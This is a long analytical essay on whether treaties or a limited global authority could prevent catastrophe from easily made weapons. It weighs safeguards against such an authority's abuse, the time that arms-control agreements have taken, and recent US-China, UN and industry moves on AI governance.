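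No treaty has yet had to control a weapon that individuals could easily make. Private people can't get fissile material, and few groups have been capable of making biological or chemical weapons. The record therefore supports treaties as a way to restrain governments, especially when there is a chokepoint in making the weapon and the weapon isn't worth much to them. It provides very little evidence about whether a treaty could get 195 governments to restrain private individuals and groups.

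## Whether a global authority could be kept from abusing its power

A global authority might be better than a treaty at making governments police individuals, but someone would also have to police the authority. No institution has ever had power over every state, so the evidence about safeguards comes from national governments and much weaker international bodies.

### A limited mandate

The simplest safeguard is to give the authority power over only a few named technologies. Its officials could inspect a laboratory, but they couldn't set taxes or ban a newspaper. Bostrom's argument adds a further limit, because it supports stronger policing only of acts that a very large majority of people, and of powerful interests within each country, strongly condemn.

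A ruler who wanted more power could broaden the mandate by reinterpreting it. The United States Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court ruled that this power covered wheat that an Ohio farmer, Roscoe Filburn, grew mostly for use on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. An authority over dangerous biology could make a similar argument for regulating breweries, hospitals and farms. The majority condition also protects minorities only weakly, since most people in a country may strongly condemn a small religion.

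Hobson and Corry recall that in the 1990s some scholars wanted to treat poverty and the environment as security issues. Ole Wæver objected that they hadn't considered how the "us-and-them" thinking of security policy would affect those fields. A ruler who wanted control over food or migration would have a reason to call either one a matter of human survival.

Limiting what officials may do doesn't limit what they learn. A surveillance video that shows whether a suspect was in a certain place also shows much that is irrelevant to the case. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call this the bundling problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. A camera installed to detect pathogen work might record a politician's affair, and an official could use the recording for blackmail.

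### Divided control

A constitution can require several bodies to agree before the authority acts, which prevents one official or one state from taking it over. But the power to veto abuses can also be used to block necessary actions. Suppose five bodies vote on each emergency measure. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being controlled by a would-be tyrant and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a justified measure.

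| Votes needed out of five | Chance that the tyrant has enough votes to act | Chance that wrongful refusals block a justified measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The excellent result for a simple majority depends on the assumption that the five bodies fail independently. A determined ruler would try to make them fail together. A ruler who controlled one body might use its money or secrets to pressure the next, or a single political movement might win seats on all five. If the ruler always captured either all five or none, the chance of capture would be 10 per cent under every voting rule.

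### Courts and expiry dates

Independent courts could release people the authority had detained unlawfully and strike down orders outside its mandate. Courts can sometimes restrain a government even in an emergency. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so, and he gave them back.

A court has no soldiers, however, so it depends on officials to obey it. A ruler who doesn't want to defy the judges openly can appoint friendlier ones or keep evidence from them. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld an order excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Government lawyers hadn't told the judges about a naval intelligence report that undermined the case for treating all Japanese Americans as dangerous.

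Secrecy would be even harder to challenge if the evidence included instructions for making a weapon, because an open hearing might spread them. Bostrom acknowledges the objection that a government becomes dangerously unaccountable if it keeps using secret information to justify harsh measures.

Expiry dates are meant to stop emergency powers from continuing simply because nobody repeals them, but the powers can be renewed. The Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. In 1937 a parliament with no opposition members renewed it. Expiry dates work better where legislators are free to refuse renewal. In 2020 some surveillance powers from the American Patriot Act of 2001 lapsed because Congress didn't renew them, although it had made most of the act's temporary powers permanent in 2006.

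Knowledge of how to make a weapon doesn't expire, so an honest official and a would-be tyrant would both ask to renew the global authority's powers, and both could point to the same real danger.

### States with their own forces

If the authority had to rely on national armies and police, those forces could refuse to carry out oppressive orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that individuals as well as whole organizations can refuse. Relying on national forces would also make it harder for the authority to conquer a state outright.

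Forces are useful only if their commanders are willing to use them. In 1932 the German state of Prussia had tens of thousands of police, who might have defended German democracy. On 20 July the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, removed Prussia's government by emergency decree. The Prussian ministers decided not to resist and went to court instead. In October the court found part of the takeover unlawful but left Papen's government in control of the police. Hermann Göring took charge of them in January 1933, and they helped to destroy German democracy.

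Local forces can also protect local oppression. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school. The students were able to attend after President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in federal troops. An army that could protect a country from a global tyrant could also keep out legitimate inspectors.

### Structured transparency

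Bostrom suggests using structured transparency to prevent the abuse of surveillance. Trask and colleagues define this as enforcing agreed rules about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it. A secret ballot is an old example, since everyone learns the result but nobody learns how anyone else voted. A bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it.

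Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts. Applied to the monitoring of laboratories, they would be:

- Input privacy: a computer checks the laboratory's records without anybody reading them.
- Output privacy: nobody can work backwards from the result to the rest of the records.
- Input verification: the inspectors have proof that the records came from the laboratory's own instruments.
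- Output verification: they also have proof that the check ran correctly.
- Flow governance: everyone with a legitimate stake has a guarantee that nobody can change the rules alone.

Cryptography can make the consent of several parties technically necessary as well as legally required. Suppose the key that unlocks a recording is the number 52. The system picks two random numbers between 0 and 99, say 17 and 68, and then a third, 67, so that the total (152) ends in 52. It gives one number each to a national court, the global authority and a civil liberties group. Any two of them can pool their numbers and still know nothing about the key, because the third number could be anything. All three together can add their numbers and take the last two digits. Real keys are far longer. More complex methods let the parties search encrypted data together and learn only the result.

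This could make it easier to oversee the people doing the monitoring, because an auditor could test their system without seeing the private data in it. It could also make inspections more acceptable to governments. Trask and colleagues mention that researchers on nuclear disarmament have begun to use ideas from cryptography so that inspectors could check a warhead without learning its secrets. The approach would help less with Iran's complaint that an attacker could use inspectors' findings to choose targets, since it is hard to hide a site's location from the people who visit it.

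A ruler could switch the software from looking for people growing pathogens to looking for people planning a protest, without breaking the encryption or any privacy guarantee. Trask and colleagues accept this, calling the tools "morally agnostic" and asking for whom an ideal flow of information is ideal. The ruler could also threaten all three key-holders or install a second set of cameras without the protections. Anyone who has seen the data legitimately may be able to copy it, a problem Trask and colleagues think nobody can ever fully solve.

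Bostrom adds that somebody might subvert the project while building it, or that design flaws might appear only after some normal use. Even a system that worked perfectly might lead other governments to build versions without the safeguards. He claims only that structured transparency could make surveillance "somewhat resistant" to misuse. Structured transparency would also limit only what a ruler knows and would not restrain his soldiers.

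### Strong enough to compel, weak enough to restrain

All these safeguards have the same problem. An authority strong enough to compel a great power may be too strong for anyone to restrain, and weakening it enough to restrain it may leave it unable to do its job.

The dilemma can be resolved in principle, because an authority could be strong enough to defeat any one state but too weak to defeat all of them together. Suppose the states have 100 units of military power between them and the strongest has 30. An authority with anything between 30 and 100 units of its own, such as 40, would meet both conditions.

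In practice the gap is narrower. If the strongest state allied with another that had 25 units, the two would have 55, and the authority couldn't compel them. A tyrant could deal with states one at a time while the others waited to see who would resist first. Nuclear weapons make these totals even less meaningful, because a state with missiles on submarines can inflict terrible damage on a much larger force. The authority might therefore have to disarm the nuclear powers before it could compel them. If it then kept its own arsenal to prevent rearmament, an option Bostrom mentions, the states would have little left to restrain it with.

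*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that better surveillance could also help catch people plotting a coup, so a global authority's monitoring could make the authority safer if outsiders could use it to watch the authority's own officials. The paper considers the design of any such institution enormously important, because a global constitution might last for an extremely long time without competition from other states. Its safeguards, whether good or bad, might last just as long, and there might be only one chance to get them right.

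### The Atomic Energy Agency as a test

The International Atomic Energy Agency is probably the closest thing to an authority over a single technology, and its statute contains several safeguards against abuse. The agency may inspect only what it has supplied or what states have asked it to inspect, and it must respect states' sovereign rights. Its board appoints the director general for a four-year term and controls how he does the job. Staff may not take instructions from outside the agency or reveal industrial secrets. The agency must spread out any nuclear material it stores so that no country or region holds a large concentration.

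The agency has never come close to tyranny, but it has had little power to abuse. When a state breaks the rules, according to Fisher (2023), the board calls on it to comply and reports it to the agency's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state still does not comply, the board can suspend or end the agency's assistance, which a state with its own enrichment plants may hardly need. When the board reported Iran in September 2026, Iran rejected the legal basis of the board's resolution, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). In November, Murphy reports, four Western governments were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling".

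The International Atomic Energy Agency's powers have grown since 1957, mainly through the optional Additional Protocol. The limits on its mandate have therefore held, but only for an agency that no great power has reason to fear.

A powerful member state could use a global authority's inspections to spy. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used a United Nations inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The authority's inspectors could go everywhere, so every intelligence service would have a reason to recruit them.

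### Federations as a test

Federal governments can compel their members, so they are a better test of whether a strong authority stays limited than bodies that cannot. In a Cato Institute essay, Somin warns that central governments gain power in crises and accuses politicians of "fair weather federalism", defending local powers only when it suits them. The American federal government spent about 3 per cent of national income in 1900 and now spends more than 20 per cent. Somin concedes that federalism has still kept many governments less centralized than they might have been.

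Switzerland has stayed much more decentralized since it became a federal state in 1848. Its cantons run their own police and schools and set their own income taxes. The federal government may collect its income tax and value-added tax only for a fixed period, and in 2018 voters extended that period to 2035. The modern federal income tax began as a wartime levy in 1941 and still exists, but the expiry date has given voters a regular chance to refuse it.

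The European Union has also stayed limited, and its members keep their own armies. But it has had trouble making the strongest members obey its rules. When France and Germany broke its limit on budget deficits, EU finance ministers suspended the penalty procedure against both in November 2003. At the other extreme, the Nazis abolished Germany's state parliaments in January 1934, a year after taking power.

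These cases show that centralization is common but not inevitable. However, they all involve governments with neighbours. A Swiss citizen who dislikes the federal government can move to France, but nobody could move outside a world authority's jurisdiction.

### Turnkey totalitarianism

A surveillance system takes years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused until an emergency. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a tyrant would only have to switch the system on.

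He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could activate only with a warrant. The police might obey the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to get rid of, and somebody might eventually misuse them out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement.

It would also be hard for people to check that the system was off. Engineers could guard against this by storing an essential part in another country, so that nobody could start the system secretly. A longer delay in fetching and installing the part would give better protection against a tyrant, but it would make the system less useful in an emergency that lasted hours.

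Bostrom replies that refusing to build the system may not be the safer choice. In a crisis, frightened governments might rush to build a worse one, with fewer safeguards and less honest intentions. A careful project begun before a crisis could reduce the total risk of tyranny by making the rushed one unnecessary.

Whether it is safer to build a global authority early and carefully depends on how likely a crisis is to produce a hurried one later. Suppose the careful system carries a 4 per cent risk of lasting tyranny and the hurried one 20 per cent. The risk from waiting is then 20 per cent multiplied by the chance of such a crisis, so building early is safer only if that chance is more than one in five.

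This assumes that the careful system's safeguards would survive the crisis. In 1978 Congress required warrants for foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized some wiretaps without them. If frightened governments removed the safeguards in half of all such crises, leaving the same 20 per cent risk as a hurried system, the chance of a crisis would have to exceed one in three for building early to be safer. Bostrom thinks some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting in return for protection against the weapon.

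### Comparing the two risks

The choice between an authority and a treaty regime comes down to a simple inequality. The authority is better only if

*B* × (*a* − *t*) × *C* > *x* × *T*

*B* is the risk of catastrophe with neither the authority nor treaties, *a* is the share of that risk the authority removes, and *t* is the share treaties remove. The extra risk of tyranny under the authority is *x*, and *C* and *T* are the losses from catastrophe and tyranny. All the risks have to cover the same period.

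Suppose the authority removes 80 per cent of the risk of catastrophe, treaties remove 50 per cent, and the authority adds 4 percentage points of tyranny risk. If catastrophe and tyranny are equally bad, the better option depends on how likely catastrophe would be without the authority or treaties.

| Baseline risk | Left under treaties | Left under the authority | Catastrophe risk avoided | Tyranny risk added | Better choice |
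|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 3 points | 4 points | Treaties |
| 20% | 10% | 4% | 6 points | 4 points | Authority |

The two are equal at a baseline of about 13 per cent. Nobody can estimate the baseline for a weapon that has not been invented accurately enough to tell whether it is above or below that figure.

The comparison depends just as much on how much of the risk treaties and the authority would each remove. If one permissive state undid most of what treaties achieved, so that they removed only 10 per cent of the risk, the authority's advantage at the lower baseline would be 7 points instead of 3. If treaties removed 70 per cent, its advantage would be only 2 points even at the higher baseline. Ćirković fears that oppression would create more attackers. If that cut the share of risk the authority removed from 80 per cent to 65, its advantage at the higher baseline would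 fall from 6 points to 3, and treaties would be better.

Caplan guessed that a world with only one country would have a 25 per cent chance of lasting totalitarianism. If the authority added that much risk, the baseline would have to be about 83 per cent over the same thousand years. But he was thinking of a full world government, and a narrower authority might be less dangerous.

The inequality can also show whether a safeguard is worth having. Suppose divided control halves the added tyranny risk to 2 points but causes delays, so that the authority removes 75 per cent of the catastrophe risk instead of 80. At the 10 per cent baseline, the authority then removes 2.5 points more catastrophe risk than treaties do. This exceeds the 2 points of added tyranny risk, so the authority becomes slightly better than treaties. If the delays meant that it removed only 65 per cent, the difference would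 be 1.5 points, and treaties would still be better.

### Why the losses are not equal

A global tyranny might never end, whereas the survivors of a catastrophe that only just met Bostrom's threshold for devastation might rebuild within a few generations. The philosopher Toby Ord, cited by 80,000 Hours, calls such a tyranny an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" and counts it as an existential catastrophe even though people would still be alive. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, also says that such a regime could last indefinitely, but rates it as less likely than some other global catastrophes.

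Nobody would be left to recover from extinction, whereas people living under a tyranny might eventually overthrow or reform it.

This example counts the permanent loss of a good future as 100 and a loss from which humanity recovers as 5. If civilization has a 90 per cent chance of recovering from devastation, the average loss is 14.5. If a global tyranny has a 50 per cent chance of being permanent, its average loss is 52.5. Extinction counts as 100. The table multiplies these losses by the same risks as before.

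| Catastrophe | Baseline risk | Loss the authority avoids | Loss from added tyranny | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devastation | 10% | 43.5 | 210 | Treaties |
| Devastation | 20% | 87 | 210 | Treaties |
| Extinction | 10% | 300 | 210 | Authority |
| Extinction | 20% | 600 | 210 | Authority |

The choice between treaties and a global authority now depends more on the kind of catastrophe than on the baseline. Treaties are better against devastation even when the baseline is 20 per cent, and the authority is better against extinction even when the baseline is 10 per cent.

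These scores reflect the priorities of people who care mostly about the distant future. Devastation could kill more than a billion people, and someone who gives more weight to those now alive would be unlikely to score it as low as 5. If devastation followed by recovery counted as 50, the average loss from devastation would be 55, about the same as from tyranny. The authority would then be better at the 20 per cent baseline and worse at 10 per cent, as when the losses were equal.

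A tyranny could also kill on that scale. Bostrom writes in a note that rulers with an AI police force might be able to kill much of their own population without fearing a revolt. He adds that they would probably have less reason for mass killing, because the same police could keep them in power without it and automation could make everyone richer.

Extinction is also much harder to cause than devastation, because an attacker would have to reach everyone, including people in remote places, so its baseline should be lower. With the scores above, the authority is worthwhile against extinction alone only if the baseline is above 7 per cent. At a baseline of 1 per cent, the authority would avoid a loss of 30 and add a loss of 210.

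## Whether effective global governance could be built in time

A global authority, treaty or coalition would not help if it were set up after the weapon became available. Whether governments could act in time depends on how long they take to agree on controls and put them into practice, and on how much warning they get.

### Bostrom's argument about timing

People who take the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously could still oppose strengthening global governance today, arguing that governments should wait to act until a particular weapon comes into view. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic. Governments would first have to convince one another that they needed an arrangement, then negotiate it, settle the details and set up the bodies to run it. Hold-outs and domestic opposition can delay this for decades, and by the time one reluctant state is ready to join, another may have changed its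 mind.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, but it can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the United States, China and several others never ratified it, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years later.

Governments might have little warning. Bostrom writes that the interval between everyone seeing the danger and needing protection from it "could even be negative". This might happen if the evidence were weak enough for some governments to dismiss it until the first attack, or if nobody could explain the danger without telling attackers how to make the weapon. A government that wanted 194 others to open their laboratories to inspectors would then have to share the secret with all of them or ask them to trust its warning.

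Bostrom's shortest estimate, "hours or days", is for switching on surveillance, not negotiating a treaty. In his example, a leading laboratory publishes a paper, and a week later a blogger seeking readers explains how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. That would leave too little time for diplomacy. If other states had to be persuaded or compelled to police their own people, that agreement would need to be in place beforehand, as would the surveillance system.

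Optimists reply that a great enough danger creates the will to deal with it. On this view, the superpowers kept their nuclear weapons because the risk of war never seemed high enough to make them disarm. Bostrom considers this argument too uncertain to rely on when civilization is at stake. A more dangerous technology might also give states stronger reasons to use it or to stay out of an agreement. But he partly agrees with the optimists, since he expects strong public support for drastic measures after several spectacular attacks.

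### How long governments have taken

The record of arms control gives both sides some support. The table counts from the start of serious talks or the first full draft, which is a somewhat arbitrary choice. (Ireland, for example, first asked the United Nations to act on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958.)

| Agreement | Talks or first draft | Opened for signature | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
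| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months |
| Outer Space Treaty | June 1966 | January 1967 | October 1967 | 1 year 4 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 5 years 8 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years |
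| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | May 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 5 months |

A treaty can also take effect long before it achieves its purpose. The last declared chemical weapons were destroyed in 2023, 43 years after the talks began.

Frightening events sometimes sped up international agreements. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages, and the two governments agreed on a direct hotline the following June. In July 1963, American, Soviet and British negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days. But their governments had been discussing a ban since 1958, and the negotiators finished quickly by leaving out underground tests, because they couldn't agree on how to inspect for them.

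The fastest agreement in the table followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Six months after the explosion, a convention took effect that requires states to report any nuclear accident likely to send dangerous radiation across a border. It doesn't require them to make their reactors safer or admit inspectors.

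Covid-19 is a less encouraging case. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted one in May 2025, after the United States had left the talks. They put off the rules for sharing pathogens and vaccines to an annex that they still had to negotiate. Even after so many deaths, they gave the organization no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

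A disaster therefore seems to help most when the agreement requires little of states or when diplomats have already negotiated most of it. Controls on a widely accessible destructive technology would require much more than reporting an accident, because states would have to watch private individuals and let outsiders check that they were doing so.

### How AI changes the timing

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the last hundred years happening ten times faster, so that the Manhattan Project takes about three months and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. A twelve-hour delay in reading a message would use up more than a third of the crisis. Robert Kennedy, who took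 part in the real negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

Institutions would not speed up to match faster technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the American drug regulator met to discuss the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator had to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If technology advanced ten times faster and diplomacy didn't, a treaty that took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention would take effect after 170 years' worth of technological change at the current pace.

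They expect progress to be uneven. Fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, such as computational biology, would advance fastest, while slow experiments would hold back drug development. That could favour attackers, since a new vaccine needs human trials and a weapon doesn't. An attacker would still need practical laboratory skill, which most of the beginners in the 2025 trial in Massachusetts lacked even with AI help.

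AI could also speed up governance. Rival governments often fail to reach a deal that would benefit both because each would have to reveal secrets that would weaken its position. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each side could give its secrets to an AI negotiator, and the two systems would work out a deal, report only its terms and delete everything else. AI could make monitoring cheaper and less intrusive too. MacAskill and Moorhouse think almost every major country would prefer a world in which nobody developed biological weapons, but an agreement to ban them has always been very hard to verify.

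However, governments would have to trust these systems, which a rival might have tampered with. They would also have to want the result. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system. More than a year later, the convention still has no verification system of any kind.

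MacAskill and Moorhouse think even superintelligent AI might not dramatically shorten the years that negotiations take. Suppose AI made research ten times faster and diplomacy twice as fast. A weapon that had been ten years away would arrive in one year, while a treaty that would have taken five years to negotiate would take two and a half. The treaty would then come a year and a half after the weapon instead of five years before it.

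### Talks between the United States and China

Recent talks between the United States and China show how quickly the two leading AI powers can act on a technology that both consider dangerous. When President Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would discuss AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington that September, they set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents.

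The Americans call the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese call it the AI Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't limit the talks to machines much more capable than people. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them to "exchange views on risks and benefits", to do so again by or in November, and to establish the channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

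The statements don't limit what either country may build, and they don't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would be serious enough to report or what notice each side would owe the other. Two months later, the public documents still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack. The convention adopted after Chernobyl is more precise because it lists the kinds of facility it covers and the facts a state must report.

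The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the main public account of what they added, which came from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He first said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then described an agreement that covered only "major" military actions. The second promise is much narrower, since an army makes thousands of minor decisions a day. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding is broader but vaguer.

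BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported a general agreement on safety, without details of what the guardrails would require. The United States had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips just before the summit. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Both governments apparently want to be able to call each other in an emergency while competing as hard as before.

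### The United Nations and the American objection

The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve as individuals and publish a yearly report on AI's opportunities and risks. The report must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe any. Governments and others discuss cooperation at the dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military uses of AI.

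The American government opposed even this. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council the previous September that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He thought nations should keep their independence and that international bureaucracies would not produce good results. At Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

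The American objection is partly about sovereignty and partly about losing a technological lead. It leaves room for some coordination, as the agreements with China show, but it rules out a global authority for as long as it remains American policy, because nobody could compel the United States to join one. China has been friendlier to international institutions and proposed a world AI cooperation organization in July 2025. But a government that is behind in a race has its own reasons to want common rules, and American officials are likely to think those reasons motivated the proposal.

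| Arrangement | What states have agreed to do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Limits on development, inspections, all other countries |
| US–China incident channel | Set up a way to report AI incidents to each other | Which incidents count, who answers, what happens next |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Keep a human involved in major military actions, by Bessent's account | Definitions of "involved" and "major", any means of checking |
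| UN scientific panel | Receive a yearly report | Policy recommendations, military AI |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discuss cooperation once a year | Binding rules, military AI |

All five are weaker than the Biological Weapons Convention, which at least contains a legal prohibition. None requires a state to stop private individuals from using AI to make a weapon.

### Calls for coordination from AI companies

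In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort on tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. Governments would need tools like these before they could promise one another to slow down.

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his call that month, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines an American law for the leading companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators stationed inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company with a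 much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than new competitors can, and a company that is ahead has more to gain from everyone slowing down. But the waiting period and the power to block training would mainly restrict the leading companies, and most of the employees who signed the letter have much less to gain than their employers. Amodei's plan could serve Anthropic's interests and still reduce the danger.

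Its larger weakness is that an American law wouldn't bind companies in other countries. Sacks's own government could fix much of this by negotiating similar rules with China, but a company would then have to persuade two governments instead of one. The letter and Amodei's proposals are good evidence that people close to the technology want coordination, but not that states would accept it.

### Build now, prepare a trigger, or wait

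Governments could build institutions before they know which weapon they are facing, negotiate an agreement now that takes effect only when a specified event occurs, or wait for a clear warning. The table shows how long the world would go without protection under each option, assuming that a new agreement takes five years and a prepared one takes six months to put into practice.

| Warning before protection is needed | Institution already built | Prepared agreement | Talks begin at the warning |
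|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | None | None | None |
| 2 years | None | None | 3 years |
| 1 month | None | 5 months | 4 years 11 months |
| No warning | None | 6 months | 5 years |

The first column of results is optimistic, because it assumes that governments finish the institution before the danger arrives and that the institution works against a weapon its designers had never seen. Nuclear inspectors, for example, would be little use against a home-made pathogen. Building the institution early also means accepting some risk of tyranny to guard against a weapon that may never exist.

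One strong reason to start early is that states bargain more easily before they know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reached superintelligence first. A country would probably prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Once a country had won, it would have no reason to agree. The Outer Space Treaty fits this pattern. It banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed them there, and states took only sixteen months to negotiate it and bring it into force. Agreement was easier because missiles on the ground already did the same job.

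More states might sign an agreement that takes effect only under set conditions, because they would have to do less at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose "if... then" agreements on the use of resources in space, which could apply only if an intelligence explosion had begun. They suggest defining its start in advance, for example as the point when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers, because otherwise each advance might seem too small to justify action. For biological weapons, governments could repeat the 2025 trial with novices every year and act if, say, a quarter of them completed the core tasks. The new trials would have to be larger to give reliable results.

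The main danger is that states will dispute the trigger or ignore it. Russia and China did not accept the automatic return of sanctions on Iran in 2025. When the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, its highest alert at the time, many governments did little until March. The six months in the table could also easily become several years if nobody pays in advance to train inspectors and build laboratories.

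Waiting does no harm if the weapon never comes. It also lets governments design controls for a danger they understand, and it avoids giving anyone new powers based on a guess. The risk of waiting depends on how much damage the first attack does. If each attack destroyed one city, the first few would be terrible, but most of the world could still respond, though in a panic and perhaps with the harshest measures available. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, governments might get no unmistakable warning before it happened.
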